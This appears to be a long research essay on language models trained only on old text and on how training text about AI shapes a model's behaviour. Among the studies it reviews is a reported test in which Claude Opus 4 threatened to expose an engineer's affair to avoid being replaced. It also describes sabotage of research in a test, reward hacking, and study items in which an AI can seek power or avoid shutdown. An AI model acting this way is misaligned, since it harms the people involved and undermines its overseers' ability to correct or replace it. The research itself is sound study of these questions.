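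Old texts contain hostile, superhuman minds in the form of demons. Faust trades his soul to one for knowledge and power. Naudé had to defend great scholars against charges of magic because people suspected that such exceptional learning had an inhuman source. A predictor with a 1650 cutoff might consider a demon a more probable source than a machine for a treatise no human could have written. The argument would still apply, because its best guess at what a demon would write could be just as manipulative as its guess for a hostile machine. This possibility isn't limited to models with a seventeenth-century cutoff. According to the historian who tested Talkie, its answers about the distant future are religious where a modern person's might draw on science fiction.

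Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a predictor might conclude that its training data comes from a simulation, and start predicting what the people or machines running the simulation would do next. They see no way to make this less likely by choosing an earlier date. An old version of this idea appears in the *Meditations* (1641), where Descartes imagined that a powerful and cunning demon was deceiving him about the entire external world. He used the idea to find something he couldn't doubt and soon argued against it, but a model trained on the book would still have the concept. It is hard to say whether any language model would give this possibility enough weight to change its predictions.

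### Inference

A model might also arrive at the idea of thinking machines without finding it in its training text. It would need the principle that bodies and perhaps minds work mechanically, the theory that complex things can evolve from simple ones, and the fact that machines can calculate. Butler combined most of these ideas within a few years of reading Darwin. Marshall designed his learning machine around 1867, and Eliot may have reached her version independently. If several Victorians could do it, a sufficiently capable model presumably could too. The ingredients appear in biology books, engineering manuals and works of philosophy, and removing all of those would leave a builder with little useful training text.

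*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference directly, with censorship of dangerous knowledge in mind. In one of its five tasks, a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other places could state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document named it. But the inference was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn more complicated structures. Identifying a city from distances is also much easier than inventing artificial intelligence from *On the Origin of Species* and a description of the Analytical Engine.

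Existing historical models are a long way from that. In the Python test by Levine and colleagues, the pre-1931 models did far worse than models trained on web text, though the comparison is uneven because web text includes code. The historical models improve slowly as they get larger.

How much Butler's text affects a model may therefore depend on how capable the model is. A weak model can repeat his argument but can't do much with it, and a very strong one could reconstruct it from Darwin and Babbage. His text would make the most difference to models in between, which could apply the argument in a new setting but wouldn't produce it without him. But anyone who wants a historical model to do serious research wants a very strong one, and removing Butler from its corpus would do little to stop it from reaching the idea.

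A strong model would also get better evidence from its prompts than from anything in its corpus. A person in 1900 would never receive a request to debug a Python program, so such a request would suggest that something strange is going on. A user could also tell the model that machines now write books, since a training cutoff doesn't limit what users say. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, to make models accept false statements in their prompts. Afterwards, the models believed between 74% and 100% of a set of false claims from public datasets, such as that Peking University dates from the eighteenth century, and didn't cite the prompt as the source.

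The model might even detect that a machine is producing its text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some models can recognise their own writing after post-training, while base models can't, so a historical base model is less likely to detect this than a historical chatbot. Detecting it would establish that at least one machine can write, so *p* would be close to 1 for text within that machine's abilities, whether the model's corpus ended in 1930 or in 1650.

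## Training experiments that add or remove text about AI

If the persona account is right, a model's behaviour should depend partly on the text about AI in its training data. Several teams have tested this by adding or removing such text. None of them used a historical model, but their results give some idea of how much a few old stories about machines could affect one's behaviour.

### Four versions of one model

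The main study is Tice, Radmard and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining*, which compares four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained each version on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion more in midtraining, a final stage of pretraining that uses longer and better documents. They tried to vary only the text about AI in the training data.

The unfiltered version used the web text as it was. For the filtered version, software removed every document that matched a blocklist. Some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including "OpenAI", "large language models" and the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Others counted only in combination, so a document that mentioned a robot stayed in unless it also contained a word like "kills" or "manipulates". The team wanted the blocklist to catch all 230 of its sample documents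 about machines or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, and accepted many false alarms, such as a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. The blocklist removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced with extra copies of other documents.

The other two versions used the unfiltered text plus documents written by other AI models. These documents made up about 1% of the total and looked like news articles, research papers, textbook chapters or passages of science fiction. In one set, AIs in difficult situations did the wrong thing, while in the other they did the right thing, often after considering the alternative.

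Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. The misaligned action usually had an obvious appeal for an AI, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompts told the base models that they were AIs. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

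The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give the results on the article questions after every version had the same post-training.

| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
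| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after post-training. The bad examples raised the misalignment rate by six percentage points on the questions they matched and did not change it on the others.

Surprisingly, the version trained on bad examples behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The improvement did not appear in a variant trained on the bad examples only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining. Its base model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, and the post-trained model still did so 48% of the time.

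It isn't clear whether early or late text matters more. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only at the end gave most of the benefit of including them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, found that starting early worked better. An AI model wrote short first-person moral reflections based on a list of principles, and the researchers inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections from the start made safer choices in moral dilemmas about AI, while one trained on them only in midtraining didn't improve. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the 3-billion-parameter one. The timing matters for historical models because old passages about machines would be scattered throughout the corpus.

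The benefit also shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character in the reflections. If the same is true of bad characters, a historical model post-trained to answer like a Victorian tutor would be unlikely to pick up much from Moxon's automaton.

None of the four pretraining mixtures gave reliable protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues further trained the models from each mixture on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all became more broadly misaligned. O'Brien, a member of the team, has since reported modestly positive results from a method that supplies an innocent explanation for the misbehaviour during training.

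### What the filtered model shows

Of the models in these experiments, the filtered model is closest to one trained on text from a world without AI. It chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, which suggests that a model can learn fairly decent behaviour from text about people, and that the usual text about AI makes its behaviour somewhat worse.

This comparison calls for caution because the unfiltered model's score of 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour the option in one position, which may explain some of the gap. The team also trained each version only once, so it's unknown how much the scores would vary between identical runs. On personality tests, the filtered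 model's answers were often closer to random, probably because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

The filtered model is also very different from a historical model. It trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of modern text about computers, software and the internet, and Tice and colleagues meant it to keep a basic knowledge of AI. It could therefore make some sense of a question about designing a successor, which a model with an 1875 cutoff probably couldn't do. When researchers asked one such model about the word "computer" for *TimeCapsule* (2026), its answer drifted from calculation to medical statistics and then to a description of a diseased lung. Its answers to the 4,174 questions would mean very little, and telling it that it was an AI would either produce confused answers or introduce the idea that the cutoff was supposed to exclude.

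The blocklist also targeted modern vocabulary. *Erewhon* never mentions AI or robots, so unless another term happened to match, the filtered model could have trained on Butler's full argument. The model's lower score is evidence about the effect of removing recent writing on AI, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of removing Victorian writing on machines.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

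Anthropic has used a similar theory to explain a well-known failure. In a fictional test scenario in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 information that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model's only real options were to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail. Most of the time, the model threatened to reveal the affair.

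A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have rewarded this behaviour by accident, or some other part of its training might have encouraged it. The third, which they now think is largely responsible, was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats, while in the test Claude was acting by itself with tools. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction, about how AIs behave in such stories. Anthropic has also put it more bluntly, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026).

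Anthropic offers several pieces of evidence.

- **More of the old safety training barely helped.** According to a shorter public post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model lowered the rate of misbehaviour only slightly and soon stopped having any effect.
- **The AI's name mattered.** In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The rate was still quite high under its own name.
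- **Stories about good AIs helped.** Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Anthropic's principles. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but misbehaviour fell significantly. In a larger experiment that added documents about the principles themselves, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.
- **Reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement.** Even a comparison model without the extra documents behaved better as this training went on, which counts against the idea that later training had caused the problem.

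This is fairly good evidence that Claude was falling back on something from pretraining. The evidence that science fiction in particular was the cause is weaker, because nobody removed the science fiction and trained the model again. Stories about good AIs could reduce misbehaviour even if stories about bad AIs hadn't caused it. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas, with no fictional AIs, also cut misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

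Claude could also have learned about blackmail from stories about people. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton" (1904), a professional blackmailer buys compromising letters and threatens to send them to his victims' future husbands. If a historical model were given a story about a clerk who faces dismissal and discovers his employer's affair, it might easily continue with the clerk writing a threatening letter, even if its corpus never mentioned machines.

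The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. But in July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers misbehaved in other ways, sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

### Inferring what the training text leaves out

A model may still work out an idea after every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training text. Research on this began with the simpler question of whether a model can act on a fact that appeared only in its training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces this research to a 2023 experiment that trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. When a prompt told the model it was Pangolin, it answered in German. So a description of a machine character can affect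 a model's behaviour even if the training text never shows the character talking.

*Connecting the Dots*, the 2024 study in which a model identified Paris from distances, went further and left the key fact out of the training text altogether. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distance and direction between five unnamed cities and known places, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. In other tasks, models inferred that a coin was biased from single flips, or identified a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. Putting up to 200 of the examples in a prompt instead of training on them worked much less well, which suggests that the inference happened during training.

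More capable models are better at this. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on every task given to both. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, after training only on descriptions of several fictional chatbots, GPT-4o could work out which one had produced some sample answers, but the smaller GPT-4o mini couldn't. Inferences with several steps are harder. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, for example to answer who taught someone's father, but only with a lot of training data.

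In all of these experiments, the model already had the concepts it needed. GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris before anyone gave it a distance, and it had about 5,000 clues for each city. A model trained on a corpus with no artificial minds would have to form the concept itself, by combining what it had learned about reasoning people and about machines, and nothing in its training would reward it for this. But the models in these experiments are far weaker than current ones, so their failures are little evidence of what a strong historical model could infer.

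### Whether a model needs to read about bad behaviour

One objection to removing text about misbehaving AI is that a model may need it to recognise and correct bad behaviour. Post-training sometimes accidentally rewards cheating, such as passing a programming test by tampering with it, which is known as reward hacking. A model trained on text about reward hacking could treat the cheating as a quirk of one badly designed exercise. Without that text, it might learn that it is the sort of character who cheats, and start to cheat elsewhere. Filtering could therefore make bad behaviour rarer to begin with but more serious when it does occur.

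The table above offers some support for this. Post-training left the filtered model's misalignment rate at 31%, while the rate for the version trained on bad examples fell from 51% to 27%. The comparison is rough, because the prompts were worded differently before and after post-training.

Tice and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think their filtered model had probably not learned the considerations behind deceptive behaviour, and they cite other research in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. They propose leaving the bad text in and adding good examples. With those examples added, filtering made little difference. The base models' misalignment rate on article questions was 4% with filtering and 9% without, and most of that gap disappeared after post-training. They would still consider removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers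 monitor a model's reasoning.

There is also a case for leaving this text out. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that expert writing about AI assistants focuses on their faults. A model that learns it is an AI assistant might therefore conclude that it should play a character that only pretends to be good. A sincere assistant and a pretender would behave identically during training, so training couldn't correct the mistake. A historical model is less likely to make this mistake, although its training text also describes many hypocrites.

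A compromise would be to keep the text but limit where it applies. Young describes a follow-up in which the same research group trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by its own token. The model learned to confine its misbehaviour to that mode.

The objection is weaker for old text. A historical model would be trained on a great deal of text about lying, forged accounts and disloyal servants, so it could recognise most kinds of cheating without Butler. It would learn nothing about resisting a shutdown or secretly copying itself to another computer, but the old machine stories don't cover these either. They also contain hardly any machines that are tempted to do harm and decide against it, which is what the most effective synthetic documents described. Removing these stories would therefore remove little useful context. Adding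 good examples would be awkward, because it would mean putting new stories about well-behaved machines in a corpus that is supposed to contain only old text.

### How far this applies to a few Victorian passages

No published experiment appears to have tested old passages about machines in amounts close to those found naturally. The middle estimate for copies and discussions of Butler's machine chapters was about 340,000 tokens, or 0.0015% of a 22-billion-token corpus. The smallest set of documents that Tice and colleagues added was about 346 million tokens, roughly a thousand times as much. Their main set of bad examples made up about 1% of the training text, nearly 700 times Butler's estimated share, and it raised misalignment by only six points on matching questions and not at all on the others. On that evidence, Butler's effect on a model's behaviour should be too small to measure. Kutasov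 and colleagues got a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories, but that is about forty times the Butler estimate, and they trained on the stories in a separate stage just before chat training.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that text about bad AIs usually changes behaviour only if it is extremely prominent in training and little post-training follows. It describes any single piece of writing as "a drop in the ocean". The group publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, so it has a stake in this being true. The argument is less convincing for an old corpus, which contains so few machine stories that each one could matter more. The small effect of the added bad examples may be misleading for the same reason, since that version of the model had also trained on the usual modern text about AI.

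The genre of the added text also matters. The closest test of Victorian fiction used out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI. In one version of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues added 5,219 of these stories, about 881 million tokens, to midtraining, but the results were disappointing compared with those from more direct documents. The researchers suggest that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. If so, a model probably wouldn't learn much from stories about Tik-Tok or Moxon's automaton either.

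But fiction did work for Kutasov and colleagues, with far fewer tokens. Their model was probably much more capable, and many of their stories explained the AI's thinking and why it acted as it did, though the researchers aren't sure which features mattered. Bierce's automaton never explains itself. Butler's essays are closer to the short, dense articles that worked best for Tice and colleagues, but they are about machines in general and never show a particular machine deciding what to do.

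The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were also small and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier work hadn't shown whether the effects carry over to leading models, last through the training that teaches models to reason, or appear in realistic tasks.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same old corpus, one with the passages about machines and one without, and compare them. This would be affordable, since each version cost Tice and colleagues about $35,000 to train. The questions would be difficult to write because they couldn't mention AI and would have to make sense to a model trained only on text from before computers existed.

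## What existing historical models say about machines and about themselves

Nobody seems to have trained such a pair, but several historical models exist, and people have been asking one of them about machines since April 2026. That model is Talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on English text from before 1931 and put on a public website where anyone can chat with it. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Anthropic's Claude also questions it there around the clock. Most of the posted answers about machines seem to come from Talkie. Users chose to post the ones they found funny or striking, so they aren't a fair sample.

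### Computers, automata and machines that think

In 1930 a computer was usually a person who did arithmetic for a living. When a user asked Talkie about the future of computers, it predicted steady, comfortably paid office work that wouldn't demand much knowledge, where "the hours of attendance will probably be from ten to six". When asked about digital computers, it described people who calculate on their fingers. Another user asked for advice on programming a computer and got instructions for levelling and setting what seems to be a kind of slide rule.

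These answers show that Talkie uses the word in its old sense. They are weak evidence about whether it has the idea of a machine that calculates or reasons, because writers before 1931 used other words for that. One user asked directly whether electric machines could ever take over the computers' work. Talkie's answer was that this was possible but unlikely, since the essence of computation is proving that a result is right, and "machinery can no more do this than it can think". The answer presents it as obvious that machines cannot think and gives no argument for it, much as Victorian writers did when they called someone a mere machine. It also has to mention thinking machines to dismiss them, as Descartes did.

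Another user adapted the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. The user asked what an automaton with human abilities would do if told to increase a horseshoe factory's output. Talkie answered that the automaton would improve the machinery, take on more workmen and lengthen the working day. The user added that nobody would ever tell the automaton to stop and that no increase would satisfy it. Talkie replied that the automaton would try to make the horseshoes more cheaply.

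Talkie can continue a story about an automaton that plans towards a goal, which is some evidence that it has the concept of artificial agency. But the user supplied the automaton's human abilities and its goal, and the automaton behaves like an ordinary Victorian factory owner. It creates jobs, and it doesn't deceive anyone or resist being stopped.

A user's question can supply the ideas in a model's answer. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole, the nineteenth-century mathematician who turned reasoning into algebra. Claude Shannon made that connection in the late 1930s, and digital computers depend on it. Talkie answered that there was no connection. A different user described an array of electrical relays, each either on or off, mentioned Boole's algebra of two values, and asked whether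 the relays could compute. Talkie agreed that they could in theory, but objected that the machine would be enormously expensive and that nobody would be willing to operate it. When the user suggested military calculations, Talkie conceded that point too. The second user had put most of Shannon's idea into the question. Any transcript in which the user is the first to mention a thinking machine is likewise weaker evidence of what the model would come up with by itself.

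Single answers are also unreliable because the model picks its words partly at random. Talkie wrote to one user that India would certainly never be free of British rule, and to another that Indian independence was certain. When asked who was president of the United States, it has named Herbert Hoover and also James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. One answer about automata could be just as unrepresentative. A missing answer also doesn't prove that the training data lacks the relevant text. A user who repeated the questions about calculating machines found that Talkie's answers sometimes mentioned Charles Babbage but didn't identify Ada Lovelace, although writers had been mentioning her work on the Analytical Engine since the 1840s.

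Nobody seems to have published Talkie's answers to questions about *Erewhon* or *R.U.R.* Such answers would be more useful than another prediction about 2026, particularly if someone asked each question a hundred times.

### A gentleman born in 1856

When a user asked Talkie to describe itself in human terms, it produced a description of a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied at Princeton, trained in law without ever practising, published several books and never married. A human answer is unsurprising because the question asked for one. The details may come from Woodrow Wilson, who was born in Virginia in 1856, went to Princeton, studied law and wrote several books. Wilson did marry, so the answer isn't a copy of his biography, but it looks more like something assembled from a biographical dictionary than a report of anything inside the model.

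*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* provides a better sample. The historian who wrote it tested Talkie before its release and asked 70 copies for their profession, age and home. The people they described were overwhelmingly male, and surprisingly many were from London. Their jobs included physician, journalist and compositor (someone who sets type for a printer). These are roughly the people who wrote and printed English text in the nineteenth century.

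ArisC, a user of the forum LessWrong, reports that Talkie also claims to remember its childhood, and wonders what this implies for the debate about whether language models are conscious. Someone replied that the great difficulty is knowing how much a model is parroting and how much it can introspect. Talkie's claim must be parroting, since it had no childhood.

Claude asked Talkie more directly whether it was a human being or some kind of machine or automaton. Talkie described itself as a living being with a body, who could reason, love, hate, hope and fear. Commenting on the exchange, Claude pointed out that text from before 1931 would contain no concept of a large language model.

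Talkie's answer that it is human doesn't show that it lacks a concept of a thinking machine. A Victorian who knew *Erewhon* by heart would also have said that he was a human being. Claude's question offered "automaton" as an option, so the model could have represented both possibilities and chosen the likelier one. The answer is evidence that Talkie predicts a human as the probable author of its words, which is mildly reassuring for a builder who wants that. But an ordinary question about oneself is the easiest case, and the answer doesn't show what the model would predict if the text it was given seemed too good for any person to have written.

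Press coverage tends to blur this distinction. Malwarebytes' *Researchers built a chatbot that only knows the world before 1931* (2026) describes Talkie as an AI that doesn't know what a language model is. David Duvenaud, one of its builders, made a narrower claim, which Futurism quotes. He said that Talkie has no system prompt, the standing instructions developers often use to tell a model what it is, and that, as far as the team can tell, such models aren't yet smart enough "to introspect well enough to figure out their cut-off date". He was talking about the date, not the concept of a language model. A more capable model could still work out when its text stops, and might then detect that questions about the internet don't fit that date.

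One online commenter expects Talkie to be more rebellious than modern models. The commenter argues that post-training teaches a model to obey, and that old text contains a lot about slaves and servants who resisted their masters. If the persona account is right, this is a reasonable worry, and it doesn't depend on what old text says about machines. But the self-descriptions don't support it, because the models describe themselves as physicians and gentlemen, who would have had servants. Another commenter would like to see Talkie take Anthropic's blackmail test. That would be interesting, but someone would have to rewrite the scenario to remove the emails and the AI.

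### How later text gets into an old corpus

Talkie's answers are harder to interpret because it was not trained only on old text. Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this with a classifier that looks for anachronisms in the short sequences of words in each document, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could already describe Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released version, with 13 billion, can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

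The difference may be partly due to size. Larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorise it, so if the two versions trained on similar text, the larger one could have learned more from the same leaks. If so, a leak too small to affect today's historical models might affect a much more capable one.

The dates of the leaked text also matter. A text that mentions the United Nations and a divided Germany was probably written after 1945, when newspapers were starting to cover the first electronic computers and often called them electronic brains. If some of those reports also leaked, a good answer about thinking machines might come more from them than from Butler. Talkie's answer about clerks who work from ten to six suggests that it learned little about electronic computers. But Malwarebytes found signs of later knowledge when it asked about television, so the leaks aren't only about politics.

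Later text can get into the training data through wrong catalogue dates, and also through material that editors add to old books. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Footnotes and commentary can get in the same way.

Transcription is a less obvious cause. Every text from before 1931 started on paper, so software has to turn images of pages into text. In tests by Levine and colleagues, conventional software made so many mistakes that models learned only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Newer systems built on AI models that can read images are more accurate, but the team found that they tend to insert modern facts. Presumably they fill in unclear words with whatever their own training makes likely. Checking dates would not catch this, because the book is old and its catalogue date is correct. The team is developing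 its own transcription system for historical text.

### Modern prefaces to *Frankenstein* and *Erewhon*

Leaked text about AI is probably spread unevenly across a corpus. A publisher who reissues an old novel usually asks someone to explain why it still matters, and for *Frankenstein* and *Erewhon* artificial intelligence is an obvious reason. In 2017, for instance, MIT Press published an edition of *Frankenstein* annotated for scientists and engineers. The editor of a reprinted Victorian cookbook has no such reason to discuss AI. So the books that most worry someone trying to exclude artificial minds are also the most likely to contain modern discussions of AI.

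These introductions are hard to catch with a filter that judges whole documents. If a modern edition of *Erewhon* adds an introduction of 3,000 words, about 97% of the document is still Victorian prose, so a scan listed under 1872 would look ordinary. A stricter filter would remove more genuinely old books that happen to contain odd phrases. Scoring each page separately would probably work better, since an introduction that discusses computers would stand out on its own.

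A modern introduction could also teach a model more than the novel does. Butler joked, changed sides and attributed his arguments to invented authors, while an editor would explain his argument seriously in a few pages and might add that later events supported it. If models learn more from sources that other text confirms, a few leaked introductions could do more to make Butler's argument credible to a model than many extra copies of *Erewhon* would.

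Luo and colleagues took several precautions with their 1913 model, TypewriterLM. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses, publishers' details on title pages and credits for editors. They also built the model's vocabulary from the old corpus. A modern model's vocabulary would include tokens for modern words, so the new model would contain some information about the present before training started.

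Rules like these work well on short additions that follow a pattern, such as "Digitized by Google", which still turns up in the output of TimeCapsule, the model with an 1875 cutoff. An introduction in ordinary prose has no such pattern, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still difficult to eliminate completely.

To check the result, they asked their model and several other historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff counts as a sign of leakage. This check is sensible for wars and treaties, but it could easily miss the kind of leak that matters here, because an essay on Butler and intelligent machines might contain no datable event. A model could learn from that essay and still pass. A better check here would use questions about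 ideas and phrases that appeared only after the cutoff, such as "electronic brain".

### Learning to converse

Nearly all the transcripts come from models after post-training, which also influences their answers. Talkie's post-training had three stages. In the first, Levine and colleagues made pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859).

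In the second stage, Talkie answered a range of artificial prompts, such as requests to summarise a document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained Talkie to give more answers like those it judged better. On a separate set of prompts, Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model, Opus 4.6, to reduce its remaining faults.

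The old books clearly influenced the chat version. The historian who tested the model thinks the base version knows the 1920s perfectly well, but the chat version seems closer to the late Victorian period. The Ranke-4B team, which built a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, has described such models as embodying their training data and not playing a role. That may be fair for a base model, but a model trained on etiquette manuals has learned a role. Different books would have taught it a different one, and the historian suggests trying records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey.

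Talkie may also have picked up its confident tone from reference books, since encyclopedias rarely contain admissions of ignorance. When a user asked several times about SVG, a modern image format, Talkie replied that the letters stood for a savings bank, then that an SVG was a wireless telegraph station, and later that a child should be told it was something nice to eat. A confident answer about automata could be equally unfounded.

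Claude's influence is harder to see. It only judges Talkie's answers, but its preferences can still change how the model talks. After this stage, the smaller version of Talkie wrote in lists, as modern chatbots often do. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use historical base models as judges in future.

Claude's judging could also have affected how Talkie describes itself. Training would have strengthened Talkie's claim to be a man if Claude preferred answers that stayed in period, and weakened it if Claude preferred answers that were open about being an AI. We can't tell from a transcript which of these happened, if either. In the third stage, Talkie also trained on conversations with an AI, and it could have learned from them to sound like an assistant without seeing any facts from after 1930.

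Mr. Chatterbox, a much smaller model trained on Victorian books, depends more heavily on modern AI. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, explains that its builder first tried to teach it conversation from the plays of Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they didn't contain enough suitable exchanges. The builder then tried dialogue from the books in the corpus, which gave poor results, and finally used conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Any resemblance to a modern assistant probably comes from those conversations. Willison thinks using them weakens the claim that the model learned from nothing later than 1899.

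Luo and colleagues went furthest in keeping modern AI out. They argue that removing modern facts isn't enough, because a modern model's wording also carries information, even when it imitates an older style. They made their first thousand answers from old books, then trained their own 1913 model to write a question for any given answer. They used it to produce many more pairs, and a modern model removed the incoherent ones, leaving 287,860. One version of the smaller set also includes 30 longer dialogues. Half come from catechisms and authors such as Lucian and Dickens, and half from debates in the British Parliament, with real speeches as the assistant's replies.

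The rule that every significant word in an answer must appear in its source passage checks only words, not ideas. It would exclude "software", but Butler made his whole case with words like "machine", "life" and "consciousness". A modern idea could therefore pass in theory, but it would have to be expressed in the vocabulary of a single old passage, and most passages are about something else.

Comparing a chat model with its own base model would help separate these influences. Levine and colleagues have released both versions of Talkie, so anyone with a powerful enough computer could have the base model continue a letter, diary or dialogue in which somebody asks the writer whether he is a man or a machine. If the base model also answers as a man, the old text is probably responsible. If only the chat model does, the cause is more likely to be the etiquette manuals or Claude.

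## How to test whether a model has the concept of artificial agency

The posted conversations with Talkie can't settle whether it has the concept of artificial agency, partly because users often introduce the idea of a thinking machine in their questions. A proper test would measure something definite and compare the result with a control, a case where the tester already knows what to expect. It should also distinguish having the concept from believing that such machines exist. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a historical model, but researchers have built most of the parts of one while studying other questions.

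### Modern words and weak models

The simplest test is to ask about artificial intelligence, but a historical model will interpret a modern term as the nearest thing in its training text. Kocur gave the Polish models eight prompts about events after 1918. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described the union as a dynastic one. *TimeCapsule* treats this tendency to reconstruct unfamiliar things from period ideas as useful to historians, but it makes testing harder, because a strange answer about artificial intelligence might show only that the term wasn't in the model's training text.

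Explaining the term causes the opposite problem. The question "Could a machine form purposes of its own and hide them from its owner?" contains the whole concept, so a model could answer sensibly just by following the description. A tester should use words from the period and leave out the part of the idea that the model is supposed to supply.

A model may also fail because it is weak. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about events from before their cutoffs, and required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The TimeCapsule model got none of 394 right. Talkie's chat version got 34.5% of its events right and its base version only 2.9%, although the chat version presumably learned most of its history from the same pretraining.

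Written answers can badly understate what a model has learned. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English texts from 1831 to 1930, partly by removing a phrase or sentence. Talkie's base version gave the real text a higher probability than any of several wrong answers 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for a similar model trained on web text. When Talkie had to write the missing text, it scored 1.5%. The two methods are marked differently, but the gap is still very large. Where possible, a tester should read a model's probabilities and not rely on its written answers.

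Testing an unrelated idea about as odd and rare as Butler's would also help. In 1818 an American army officer, John Cleves Symmes, announced that the earth was hollow and open at the poles, and satirists and novelists took up the theory. If a model can't explain or use the hollow-earth theory at all, its failure with thinking machines is very weak evidence that it lacks the concept of artificial agency.

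### Surprisal on matched sentences

A tester can measure how much less probability a model assigns to the word "wished" when its subject is a machine instead of a clerk, since wishing is ordinary for a clerk but not for a machine.

Builders of historical models already use surprisal to check cutoff dates. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature and averaged Talkie's surprisal by decade. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's base version averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Later events might be harder for any model to predict, so Luo and colleagues also tested a modern Llama model, whose surprisal stayed fairly flat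 over the same period.

These tests are about events, but artificial agency is an idea, so Kocur's comparison of old and new vocabulary is a closer match. Kocur wrote a sentence for each of 14 period terms and 14 later ones, all in the style of the period. The largest historical model predicted the later terms far less well than a modern Polish model did, but it predicted the period terms better (a surprisal of 0.89 bits per byte against 1.39). If it were simply a worse model overall, it would have predicted both sets less well.

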